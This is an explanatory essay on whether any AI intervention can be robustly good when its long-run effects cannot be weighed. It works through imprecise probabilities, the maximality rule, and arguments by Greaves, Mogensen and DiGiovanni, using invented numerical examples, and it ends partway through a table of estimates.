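# Whether any AI intervention is robustly good when its long-run effects cannot be weighed

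## What it takes for an AI intervention to count as robustly good

An AI intervention is a deliberate attempt to change how artificial intelligence develops. Many of the philanthropists who fund research and the activists who lobby for treaties believe that AI could alter the course of civilisation for a very long time. But they disagree about what a good future would contain, and none of them can predict the future far ahead. So they often look for interventions that are robustly good, meaning better than doing nothing on every reasonable moral view and every reasonable estimate of the consequences. Two arguments cast doubt on whether they can find any. The first is based on complex cluelessness, which means having systematic reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects from an action, but no principled way to weigh them. The second is based on constraints, which are moral rules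 against doing harm that hold even when breaking them would prevent somewhat greater harm.

A foundation with ten million dollars could fund a research programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. It could instead fund a campaign for an international pause, in which governments would agree to stop training more powerful systems for some years, or it could save the money.

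### The arithmetic behind the choice

For this funder, inaction means saving its money, and every action is compared with that baseline. An action's sign is positive if it leads to a better overall result than inaction, and negative if it leads to a worse one. If the future is worth 100 units when the funder saves and 103 when it backs the campaign, the campaign scores 103 − 100 = +3. The baseline also includes anything the saved money would later buy. If that is worth 2 units, the baseline rises to 102 and the campaign scores only 103 − 102 = +1.

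The funder can't observe these futures in advance, so it needs credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. If its credence that the alignment programme will succeed is 0.4, its credence that the programme will fail is 0.6. Suppose success is worth +10 and failure −5, because a failed programme still speeds up AI capabilities. The expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, which is (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × −5) = +1.

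It is hard to say where the 0.4 comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) raises the same difficulty with a climate example. If 0.75 is the right credence that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, it is hard to say why 0.75001 is not. One response is to replace the single number with a representor, the set of all probability functions that the evidence leaves reasonable. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. *A note against the maximality rule*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 that an AI pause lowers existential risk. If a pause that works is worth +10 and one that backfires is worth −10, the campaign's expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, where p is the probability that the pause works. The expected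 value is therefore −1 when p is 0.45 and +3 when p is 0.65.

When each option can have several expected values, "choose the highest" no longer identifies a best option. Under the maximality rule, one of several that Troffaes (2018) compares in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, option A is better than option B only if A has the higher expected value on every function in the representor. Saving has an expected value of 0, while the pause campaign has −1 on one function and +3 on another, so neither is better than the other. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, adds that an act is permissible as long as no alternative has a higher expected value on every function, so the funder may campaign or save.

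Options like these two are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If the campaign and saving were equally good, adding half a unit to the campaign on every function would make it better. Here, that addition changes the campaign's range to −0.5 to +3.5, which still straddles zero, so the two remain incomparable.

### The screening test

Maximality holds the moral view fixed and varies the probabilities. Robustness screening varies both. Write EV(A, v, p) for the expected value of option A by moral view v and probability function p. Then A passes if and only if

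EV(A, v, p) > EV(inaction, v, p) for every view v on the list and every function p in the representor.

The list should include the total view, which adds up all the good and bad in all lives and so treats human extinction as an enormous loss, and the suffering-focused view, which counts only how much suffering the future contains. The two views can differ on whether alignment research is good. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, pointed out that some futures in which AI wipes out humanity would involve no astronomical suffering, because the AI has little or no interest in consciousness. Work that prevents extinction may therefore keep open futures that contain far more suffering.

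Suppose the representor contains two probability functions, p and q. On p, the pause has a 0.65 chance of working and the alignment programme 0.4. On q, the chances are 0.45 and 0.5. Suppose also that the suffering-focused view halves the stakes of the pause, and that on this view a successful alignment programme is worth −2 and a failed one 0. Saving is the baseline, so the table includes a third, modest intervention, a public register of AI accidents. The register has a 0.3 chance of being useful on p and 0.2 on q, and otherwise does nothing. If useful, it is worth +1 on the total view and +0.5 on the suffering-focused one. All these numbers are invented.

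| Option | Total view, p | Total view, q | Suffering-focused, p | Suffering-focused, q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident register | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.15 | +0.1 | passes |
| Alignment programme | +1 | +2.5 | −0.8 | −1 | fails on morals |
| Pause campaign | +3 | −1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | fails on facts |

The alignment programme fails because the moral views disagree about it, and no evidence about how well the research would go can resolve that disagreement. The pause also fails, but both views agree on whether it is good or bad once the probabilities are fixed, so better evidence could in principle make it pass. The register passes because of how the example sets it up, and real interventions may not resemble it.

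The test needs only the sign in each cell, so nobody has to decide how a unit of value on one moral view compares with a unit on another.

People who call an intervention robustly good don't always mean the strict test, which requires an option to be better than inaction in every cell. A weaker form requires it to be worse in none and better in some. A technical paper that helps on the total view and leaves suffering unchanged would meet the weaker form but fail the strict one. The loosest form requires an option to be better in most cells, so the result depends on which probability functions are included. The pause campaign is ahead in two cells of four. Adding two functions that give a pause a 0.55 and a 0.60 chance of working puts it ahead in six of eight, while adding 0.46 and 0.47 instead puts it ahead in two of eight. The full range from 0.45 to 0.65 contains infinitely many functions,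 so "most" has no meaning until someone assigns them weights. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, weighting the functions and averaging them yields a single probability again. Equal weights across the range give 0.55, an expected value of +1, and no incomparability. The funder is then acting on a best guess, which is a different policy from screening.

The strict test also has a one-way property. Each pair of a view and a function rules out the options that fail to beat inaction there, and the passing set is whatever survives all the pairs. Adding a view or a function can remove survivors but can never bring an option back. Suppose the funder comes to think it reasonable that an accident register would reassure the public falsely, and admits a function on which the register scores −0.1. Nothing in the table passes any more. (The weaker form has a small exception: an option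 level with inaction everywhere would start to pass if a new function put it ahead somewhere.)

The result of the test therefore depends heavily on which probability functions and moral views count as "reasonable". If the funder admits every probability function, including one that assigns probability 1 to each intervention backfiring, no intervention passes and the test is useless. If the funder admits only one function and one moral view, the test reduces to ordinary expected value. Mogensen concedes that no worked-out theory of evidence determines which functions belong in a representor, and bases the case for wide representors largely on intuition.

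### Why anyone would want so strict a test

Whether an AI intervention counts as robustly good depends partly on whether it holds up under different values. Commenting on Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Jamie Harris suggested that future life might turn out to be net negative, so that work preserving humanity's chance to spread would enable something bad. Harris also raised nearly the opposite worry, that AI might be very beneficial and its risks easy to overcome, in which case safety work delays the benefits. A funder unsure which of these to believe would like an option that is good either way.

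Screening also helps people with different moral views avoid working against each other. If a donor with the total view pays for alignment research and a donor with the suffering-focused view pays to obstruct it, much of their spending cancels out. Both gain from the accident register, so they can fund it together without resolving their disagreement.

Some people also worry that an intervention could backfire. Linch (2023) co-wrote a fundraising post for EA Funds, which makes small grants to altruistic projects. In the comments, one participant listed ways a grant for alignment research might do harm. The research might make systems safe enough that companies push capabilities further than they otherwise would, or it might avert a small disaster that would have prompted governments to act.

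A grant-maker at the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, was blunter in the same thread, writing in a personal capacity, "I don't think it's possible to do robustly positive actions in longtermism." Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. By "robustly positive" the grant-maker meant having a high probability of being net positive for the long-term future, with a threshold of perhaps 70%, or even 60%. The grant-maker argued that any specific plan, such as persuading one senator to back one bill, depends on many steps, all of which have to succeed.

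That is a different standard from the screening test, and a project can pass one while failing the other. A project with a 30% chance of +10 and a 70% chance of −1 misses the 60% bar, but its expected value is 3 − 0.7 = +2.3. A project with a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −20 clears the bar, but its expected value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. So the comment, taken literally, doesn't show that nothing passes. It comes closer to showing this where the grant-maker admits not knowing whether people who think in similar ways have done net good or net harm so far, and says there is a strong case for each.

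The grant-maker also described how someone might hope to regain robustness by making many small bets, each slightly more likely to help than to harm, so that the luck averages out. If each of 100 independent grants has a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −1, the total is positive about 97% of the time. But the grant-maker worried that a single terrible grant could outweigh all the good ones, that grants sharing a worldview tend to fail together, and that a lifetime may not contain enough bets that matter. If all 100 grants succeed or fail together, the chance of a positive total drops to 60%.

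A further difficulty arises if the representor also contains a function on which each grant has only a 45% chance of helping. On that function, the same 100 independent grants end up ahead only about 13% of the time, so spreading the money makes a bad result more likely. Averaging protects against bad luck, but it doesn't help a funder who can't tell whether each grant is more likely than not to help. None of this persuaded the grant-maker to stop. The comment favours much more care, because the future will be large and at least partly open to influence.

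### Passing the test and being the best choice

Suppose the funder runs the screening test, finds that only the accident register passes, and pays for it. It may have chosen badly.

On the total view alone, the alignment programme scores +1 and +2.5 in the table, against the register's +0.3 and +0.2, so it is better on both functions. A funder who holds the total view should not pick the register over the programme, even though the register passed and the programme failed, because the programme failed on account of a moral view this funder doesn't hold. A funder who is unsure between the two views has no such ranking, since the programme scores higher than the register in two cells and lower in the other two.

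The pause campaign raises the same problem without any moral disagreement. It scores higher than the register on p (+3 against +0.3) and lower on q (−1 against +0.2). In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) describes this pattern in general terms for impartial altruists, people who judge actions by their total effects on everyone affected, however distant in space or time. If one option is better than doing nothing and another is incomparable with both, then doing nothing is ruled out, but there is no reason to prefer the robustly positive option to the other one. Here, the register rules out saving but not the pause campaign.

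Whether an option is permissible therefore depends on which other options are available. If the only options are saving and the pause campaign, Mogensen's account permits both. If the register is also available, the account no longer permits saving, even though nobody has learned anything new about saving or the campaign.

DiGiovanni argues that people who would rather wait and study may have no expected-value reason to do so. Suppose a funder who does nothing now will later take an action that is neither robustly positive nor robustly negative, while a funder who spends the time thinking will later find a robustly positive one. If the two later actions are incomparable, expected value does not favour thinking over doing nothing. DiGiovanni calls this picture oversimplified and leaves open that some other principle would favour thinking.

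Whether an intervention passes the test can also depend on what other people do. Suppose a second foundation is about to fund the pause campaign, but would drop it if the first foundation launched the register. The register then scores 0.3 − 3 = −2.7 on the total view with p. It fails because it displaces the campaign, even though the campaign was not robustly good itself.

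## Cluelessness: when long-run effects cannot be weighed

The scores for the accident register and the pause campaign covered only effects that a funder could identify in advance. Every action also has effects that nobody can identify, and these continue for as long as people exist. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that these effects are so large that anyone who judges actions by their consequences has almost no idea which actions are right. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

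### How a small act changes who is born

*Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, by Shiller, quotes an example from Lenman set in southern Germany a century before the birth of Jesus. A bandit called Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, and he spares her on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so sparing her eventually leads to Hitler's crimes.

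Much smaller acts can have effects of this kind. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point on their journeys at a different time, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child will do different things from the child who would otherwise have existed, and will in turn change whom other people meet. In Shiller's reconstruction of Lenman's reasoning, the number of changed people at least doubles with each generation. One changed child becomes more than a thousand after ten generations and more than a million after twenty. (The argument from constraints counts some of these changes as harms, which is a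 separate matter.)

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. The foreseeable consequences of an act are a tiny part of its actual consequences. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, as consequentialism holds, people can't tell whether most important acts are right. These acts include Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which also changed who was born afterwards. But people can tell that this decision was wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false. Greaves thinks the problem also affects other moral theories, because any plausible one gives consequences some weight. A funder can't avoid it just by rejecting consequentialism.

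The problem would go away if distant effects faded. The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that they do, and Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of changed lives grows over time, and that the difference between one child's lifetime of actions and those of the child who would otherwise have been born easily outweighs the benefit of one old lady crossing safely.

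The effects do not fully cancel out either. If each of n independent effects is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, the total is on average about 0.8√n away from zero. That distance is 8 for a hundred effects and 800 for a million, so it soon far exceeds a foreseeable benefit of +1. Greaves concludes that nobody can justifiably be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

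Shiller disputes this for a world in which some events are genuinely random. Suppose one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. After each toss, the player keeps the same coin if it landed its usual way and switches coins if it didn't. The hundredth toss matches the first coin's bias just under 51% of the time, so the choice of starting coin barely affects the result. Shiller thinks the effects of routine acts fade in the same way, because later chance events keep reversing them.

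But this works only if the reversals continue. The tenth toss still matches the first coin's bias about 83% of the time, so a player who stopped there would preserve much of the first coin's influence. Lock-in, an event after which the course of civilisation is very hard to change, would similarly stop the reversals. If AI could cause lock-in, the effects of AI interventions might not fade even if the effects of ordinary acts do. Shiller allows for such exceptions and limits the claim to routine acts.

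### Why symmetry rescues ordinary acts

People can compare the expected values of two acts without knowing which will turn out better. Suppose that helping an old lady is worth +1, but has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, whose harm is worth −100 million. That chance contributes −100 to the act's expected value. But walking past her could just as plausibly lead to the dictator, so its expected value also includes −100. Helping her therefore has the higher expected value, by (1 − 100) − (−100) = +1.

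Greaves argues that every such story has an equally plausible counterpart. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between two acts, even though they will almost certainly determine which act turns out better. She calls this simple cluelessness and does not think it threatens ordinary decisions.

Her reply relies on some form of the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when their evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and applying it without limits does lead to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and an onlooker knows only that each cover has a single colour. The onlooker's credence in red should be 1/2 if they divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 if they divide them into ten colours.

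Greaves answers that this refutes only the unlimited principle. Someone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has a heads side and a tails side should still have a credence of 1/2 in heads. Medical researchers also rely on indifference when they assume a "flat" starting probability before looking at a trial's results. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly argues that nobody can defend the principle independently but that practical rationality can't do without it. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the limited version for most of the cases that matter. Her argument depends on people being able to recognise a suitable case when they see one.

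An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, does without the principle. It argues that saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, and that ignorance of the long term doesn't change this because nobody has offered competing reasons. For some choices, however, people have offered such reasons.

### When there are reasons on both sides

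Greaves calls these cases complex. For two actions, A1 and A2, she gives three conditions:

- **CC1:** there are some reasons to think that A1's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than A2's.
- **CC2:** there are also some reasons to think that A2's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than A1's.
- **CC3:** it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

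Greaves uses "unforeseeable" in a special sense, since people evidently know something about these consequences. She counts an effect as foreseeable if there is a clear overall reason to think it more likely after one action than after the other, even if it is very unlikely either way. An effect is unforeseeable if there is no such overall reason.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. The standard calculation of its effectiveness counts only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But the children who survive will grow up and have children of their own, and lower child mortality also affects how many babies other parents have. If the overall effect is a larger population, there are reasonable arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect could be much larger than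 the benefit to the children themselves. Greaves also mentions the political worry that outside funding for health services may weaken the pressure on governments to provide them.

A donor can't treat these arguments as evenly balanced. Each story about the old lady has a mirror image, but the arguments that the world is overpopulated and that it is underpopulated rest on different kinds of evidence. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its opposite whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

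### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity could achieve something as good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. An impartial altruist would apparently have to prefer the nets. Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow, and the argument has four premises:

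1. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is too ambiguous to support one precise probability function, so a rational donor has a representor with many.
3. At least one function in that representor gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
4. The donor follows the maximality rule.

Premise 1 depends on how many people might live in the future. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so the estimate implies that 10⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. At that rate, a donation that saves one child but raises the probability of extinction by more than one in 10¹⁶ does more harm than good.

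For premise 2, Mogensen reviews the evidence on population. Many studies find that when child mortality falls, birth rates fall enough to offset the effect on population, but others find only a partial offset. A larger population might strain the environment more or produce more inventions, and either could change the risk of extinction. Mogensen thinks a single precise probability would radically understate this uncertainty. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who argues more generally that people with ambiguous evidence should not assign precise probabilities. Elga disagrees and holds that credences should always be precise.

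Premise 3 rests on the intuition that representors should be wide. It requires only that a rational donor's representor contain one probability function on which the nets make extinction very slightly more likely than the wishes do, and Mogensen puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies this.

If all four premises hold, the donor prefers neither the nets nor the wishes, because at least one function in the representor ranks the nets lower and others rank them higher.

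Mogensen does not endorse this result, and claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out. Mogensen is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings of charities are right. The difficulty is finding a decision theory that supports those rankings, gives full weight to the far future and doesn't play down the uncertainty. Mogensen also doubts that altruists would have to favour projects aimed directly at the far future, such as spreading awareness of the dangers of AI, because there is no good evidence that such projects achieve their ultimate aims.

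A Forum post, *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness*, makes the opposite complaint, that Mogensen's paper plays down the uncertainty. The paper's examples cover only effects that somebody has thought of, and being unaware of other consequences would add to the difficulty.

### Why a small reason does not settle the matter

Someone might accept all this and still think a donor should act on whatever small evidence there is. The nets do save children, and perhaps that should decide the matter if nothing else does. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes suggest a similar reply to Lenman, that one life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

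The half unit added to the pause campaign was not enough to make it better than saving, and long-run effects can make the range far wider. Suppose the difference in expected value between two options, A − B, runs from −100 to +100 across the representor. Adding 1 to A changes the range to −99 to +101, and adding 50 changes it to −50 to +150, so in both cases A is still worse on some functions. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. A is better on every function only if the addition is greater than 100.

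Every function in the representor includes the full +1 for the saved child, so every function ranks A with the addition above A without it. A small reason can therefore settle a choice between two versions of the same project. If two alignment programmes differ only in how much money they waste, the funder should choose the less wasteful one. But the same saving may not be enough to make the programme better than a pause campaign or than doing nothing.

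The same is true of evidence. Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, describes a detective who knows that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 accuse Smith, but the footprints are Jones's. Smith has an alibi and a criminal past, while Jones has neither. The gun was Smith's, but a lie detector that is right 71% of the time points to Jones. The detective has no idea who did it, and then learns that 69 witnesses accused Smith, not 68. Schoenfield thinks the detective can reasonably remain undecided. By contrast, someone who believes a coin is fair and then gets any evidence of a slight bias towards heads should think heads more likely than tails.

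Suppose the detective's credence in Smith's guilt ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the extra witness multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.1 on every credence function. The range becomes roughly 0.32 to 0.72, which still leaves the question open. A precise credence of 0.5 would have risen to about 0.52, favouring Smith's guilt. Raising every function above 0.5 would take nine such witnesses.

So a representor doesn't make evidence useless, but it can greatly increase how much evidence a person needs. That is a serious problem for interventions meant to affect the far future, whose results nobody can observe in time. (Schoenfield's own position is that the evidence always supports a precise credence, but that people with limited abilities are not always required to have one.)

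### A commute and a research programme

*The Cluelessness Objection*, on Utilitarianism.net, uses driving as an example of a small choice with unpredictable long-run effects. Suppose an AI safety researcher can drive to work by either of two similar roads. The choice will eventually affect who is born, and those people might include an engineer who builds a catastrophic AI system or one who prevents a catastrophe. But the researcher has no reason to think that either road is more likely than the other to lead to either engineer's birth. This is simple cluelessness, and the researcher can choose the road with less traffic.

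The research itself is a complex case. If it makes AI models more reliable, it could speed up AI development, because companies can sell reliable models more widely. It could also slow development if it reveals dangers that persuade companies or governments to hold back. And it isn't clear whether faster development would be bad, since it would leave less time to solve safety problems but bring the benefits of AI sooner. These arguments are not symmetrical, and there is no obvious way to weigh them, so all three of Greaves's conditions are met.

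Some invented numbers show how the two uncertainties combine. Suppose faster development is worth either −100 or +100, and slower development is worth the opposite. Let s be the probability that the research speeds development up rather than slowing it down, and let b be the probability that faster development is bad. If s and b are independent, the expected long-run effect is

100 × (2s − 1) × (1 − 2b).

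If s and b can each be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the result ranges from −16 to +16. If the research also has a direct benefit of +1, the range is −15 to +17.

If a careful study showed that s is exactly 0.7, the range would stay the same, because b could still be 0.3 or 0.7. A funder who learns how safety research affects the pace of AI still doesn't know whether to pay for it, unless they also know whether that pace is too fast or too slow. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay on imprecise beliefs, raises the possibility that most interventions are like this, and that people therefore have no reason to consider them good, bad or exactly neutral for the far future.

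### Whether the line between simple and complex holds

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her, and they may grow up more charitable as a result and support effective altruism, whose effects Greaves herself treats as complex. The same objection applies to the choice between two roads to work. If one road passes the home of a colleague who sometimes wants a lift, the conversations in the car might systematically affect the research.

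Greaves's conditions require a *substantial* difference, but a difference can be substantial even when it is very improbable. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, changing the probability of extinction by one in 10¹⁵ is worth ten lives in expectation.

A more promising way to draw the line comes from an example of Joyce's that Mogensen discusses for another purpose. Each coin in an urn has a black side and a grey side. For every coin biased towards black, the urn contains another equally biased towards grey. Someone who draws a coin at random has no idea how it is biased, but should have a credence of exactly 1/2 that it will land grey side up, because the urn's contents are symmetrical. Similarly, a choice could count as simple if swapping the two options would leave all the evidence unchanged.

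This line is principled, but Yim is right that few real choices fall exactly on the simple side of it. It doesn't follow that every choice is as difficult as the one about safety research, because the difficulty depends on how wide the range of long-run effects is compared with the foreseeable difference. If taking the quieter road has a foreseeable benefit of +1 and its long-run effects range from −0.01 to +0.01, the total is positive on every function. But so narrow a range is hard to justify. If the units are lives and 10¹⁶ of them are at stake, the probabilities of extinction on the two roads must match to within one in 10¹⁸. Only an argument from symmetry could support such a close match, and the roads are no longer symmetric once the colleague wants a lift.

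Experience may help us judge some ordinary acts. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that people have good reason to follow strategies based on them. This argument applies better to kindness to strangers than to AI policy, because there are no earlier transitions to advanced AI to learn from.

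Greaves herself raises a doubt about how much complex cluelessness matters. Her three conditions also apply to choosing a job, having children, giving up caffeine or taking a country to war. Most people make such personal decisions somewhat arbitrarily, without feeling especially troubled. She suggests that either altruists are wrong to feel paralysed, or the three conditions don't explain what is troubling them. This may reassure a funder who only needs to make a decision, but it doesn't help an intervention pass robustness screening.

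## The argument from consequences nobody has thought of

Greaves's three conditions concern reasons people can state, such as the arguments about whether a larger population would be good. But a foundation that funds AI safety work hasn't thought of some effects of its work at all, and has thought of others only in outline, such as "an AI takeover" without details of which AI takes over or what it does next. DiGiovanni calls both of these unawareness, and argued in a 2025 series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that it leaves impartial altruists with no grounds for preferring any action to any other.

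Unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty. A gambler betting on a die doesn't know which face will come up, but knows that there are six faces and what each one pays. Now suppose the die has an unknown number of faces, and the gambler has seen only four, with payouts too smudged to read exactly. The gambler can still bet, but it is no longer obvious what the bet's "expected value" means. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have replied that this is only more uncertainty, since people who lack information about outcomes can still trade them off. DiGiovanni answers that an impartial altruist's values apply to complete, detailed histories of the world, and nobody has such histories in mind when choosing.

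### Three premises and a conclusion

DiGiovanni restated the argument in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (2026) so that critics could say which step they reject. In the argument, to "impartially prefer" A to B means to prefer A because of an impartial comparison of everything that might follow from each.

- **Normative premise:** a person has justification for impartially preferring A to B only if they expect, in some broad sense, that an idealised version of themselves would give A the higher expected value. The idealised self has the same evidence but can add up every possible consequence.
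- **Conceptual premise:** if a person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no argument for expecting the idealised self to rank A above B, below B or level with B. A and B are then incomparable.
- **Empirical premise:** people's understanding of the consequences is that coarse for any pair of actions.
- **Conclusion:** nobody has justification for impartially preferring any action to any other.

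The normative premise rules out appealing to a rule of thumb without defending it. A funder who backs alignment research because "it's usually good to work on neglected problems" still has to explain why that rule should be a reliable guide to total consequences across all of time. The premise doesn't require the funder to be certain of the idealised self's answer, or even to put a number on it. Someone with exactly as much reason to think the answer would be +5 as −5, and likewise for every other size, should expect zero.

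The conceptual premise is that people shouldn't give actions single, precise expected values, and that they also shouldn't always force a ranking by "best guess". Someone could accept the first part and still insist that careful thought always leaves one option ahead on balance. DiGiovanni thinks the second part and the normative premise are the least explored, and that new criticism should focus on them.

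His conclusion is only that a funder lacks grounds for thinking the reasons for backing a safety project outweigh the reasons against it. The reasons for backing it may still be good. Rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion also still apply, because they don't depend on whether the total consequences are good. The practical consequences of rejecting the argument depend on which premise is rejected. Someone who rejects the normative premise may be free to set aside the effects they can't weigh, while someone who insists on best guesses has to include every strange consideration about the far future in the guess.

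### Expected value with a catch-all

DiGiovanni modifies the usual expected value calculation to compare actions under unawareness. The funder first lists the hypotheses it has thought of, such as "a misaligned AI takes over" or "an AI that obeys fairly benevolent people takes over". It then adds a catch-all, one hypothesis that covers every possible world the others leave out.

Each of these hypotheses is too vague to have one value, so the funder imagines more specific versions. A misaligned AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. The funder gives each version a value, but has no principled way to say how likely each one is. One reasonable probability function might give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.2 and 0.8. If the paperclip version is worth 0 and the other is worth 10, the hypothesis is worth 2 on the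 first function and 8 on the second. Even if the funder knew that the probability of a misaligned AI taking over was exactly 0.1, the hypothesis would still contribute anything from 0.2 to 0.8 to the total.

The funder repeats this for every hypothesis, including the catch-all, and gets a set of expected values for each action. It then compares the actions using the maximality rule.

Two actions are incomparable only if the difference between them is positive on some reasonable functions and negative on others. Wide ranges alone don't guarantee this, since one action may still be ahead on every function. The argument therefore needs more than the truism that the far future is hard to value.

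DiGiovanni admits that the values in the model are arbitrary, because nobody can really picture the specific worlds they stand for. He calls the model the least bad way to formalise a vague state of mind.

### Why the estimates spread so widely

Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that imprecision wouldn't undermine the case for work on AI risk. They doubted that any reasonable representor contains even one probability function on which such work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they badly understate how often an intervention could backfire, and he gives two reasons to expect a much wider range of estimates.

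People don't discover hypotheses at random. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences, learns of a new worry, that the campaign could help misaligned AIs take over by winning them human sympathy. By Bayes' rule, this should make her more pessimistic about the consequences she still hasn't thought of only if she was more likely to come across the worry when those consequences are mostly bad than when they are mostly good. If it was three times as likely in the bad case, a starting credence of 50% that they are mostly bad rises to 75%. If she heard the worry from friends who enjoy clever objections and would have found one either way, her credence stays at 50%.

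She has little basis for choosing between these figures. People eager to act may think of benefits more readily, and risk-averse people may think of dangers. The consequences people think of also depend on whom they talk to and which ideas caught on early in their community. DiGiovanni argues that nobody knows the net direction of these biases, and that the verdict on a far-reaching action is unusually sensitive to it.

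The other reason is that even the hypotheses people do have are coarse. An analysis could replace the catch-all with exhaustive categories of futures, based on whether alignment succeeds, whether one AI system dominates and so on, but each category would still contain many unexamined possibilities. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 categories, and twenty produce more than a million. Nobody can assign sensible probabilities to that many, so a real analysis stops after a few features.

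In one category of the digital-minds case, it is hard to tell which AI systems have experiences, most people want tight control over AIs but wouldn't if they saw them as persons, and misaligned AIs cooperate more with those who treat them well. Whether the campaign is good in this category depends on how much more the AIs cooperate and how much control people give up. The category doesn't specify either amount, so each category needs its own catch-all.

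### Four futures for a safety research programme

DiGiovanni works through an AI case with invented numbers. A funder is considering a safety research programme, and most of the value at stake depends on which of four futures civilisation ends up in:

- **Rogue AI:** AIs that have disempowered humans lock in their own values and then colonise space.
- **Benevolent humans:** relatively benevolent people lock in their values, and their civilisation colonises space.
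- **Malevolent humans:** the same, with relatively malevolent people.
- **Other:** everything else, including futures in which nobody from Earth colonises space.

In the model, the programme can change how likely each future is but not how good it would be. The programme's net effect is therefore the sum over all four futures of the change in each future's probability multiplied by that future's value. Since the four probabilities sum to 1, the changes must sum to 0, so the change for malevolent humans follows from the other three.

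| | Rogue AI | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | −0.02 to +0.01 | −0.005 to +0.01 | follows from the rest | −0.021 to +0.026 |
| Value | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

Each range reflects considerations on both sides. The programme might directly reduce the chance of a rogue AI and inspire other people to work on safety. But it might also speed up AI capabilities, make companies complacent or attract researchers who would have done more good elsewhere. It could affect "other" through a race between countries that ends in a war with new weapons. The value of "other" depends partly on whether alien civilisations would colonise the space that humans leave empty, and what they would do with it.

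DiGiovanni then picks three pairs of estimates from inside these ranges.

| Estimate | Rogue: change, value | Benevolent: change, value | Malevolent: change, value | Other: change, value | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −0.020, 0.7 | +0.0100, 2.0 | +0.001, −0.2 | +0.0090, 0.0 | +0.0058 |
| 1b | −0.020, 0.7 | +0.0100, 0.2 | +0.001, −0.2 | +0.0090, 0.0 | −0.0122 |
| 2a | −0.005, 0.0 | +0.0100, 0.6 | +0.005, −0.1 | −0.0100, 0.5 | +0.0005 |
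| 2b | +0.005, 0.0 | +0.0100, 0.6 | +0.005, −0.1 | −0.0200, 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 3a | −0.002, 0.1 | +0.0020, 0.6 | 0, −0.5 | 0.0000, −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| 3b | −0.002, 0.1 | +0.0004, 0.6 | 0, −0.5 | +0.0016, −0.2 | −0.0003 |

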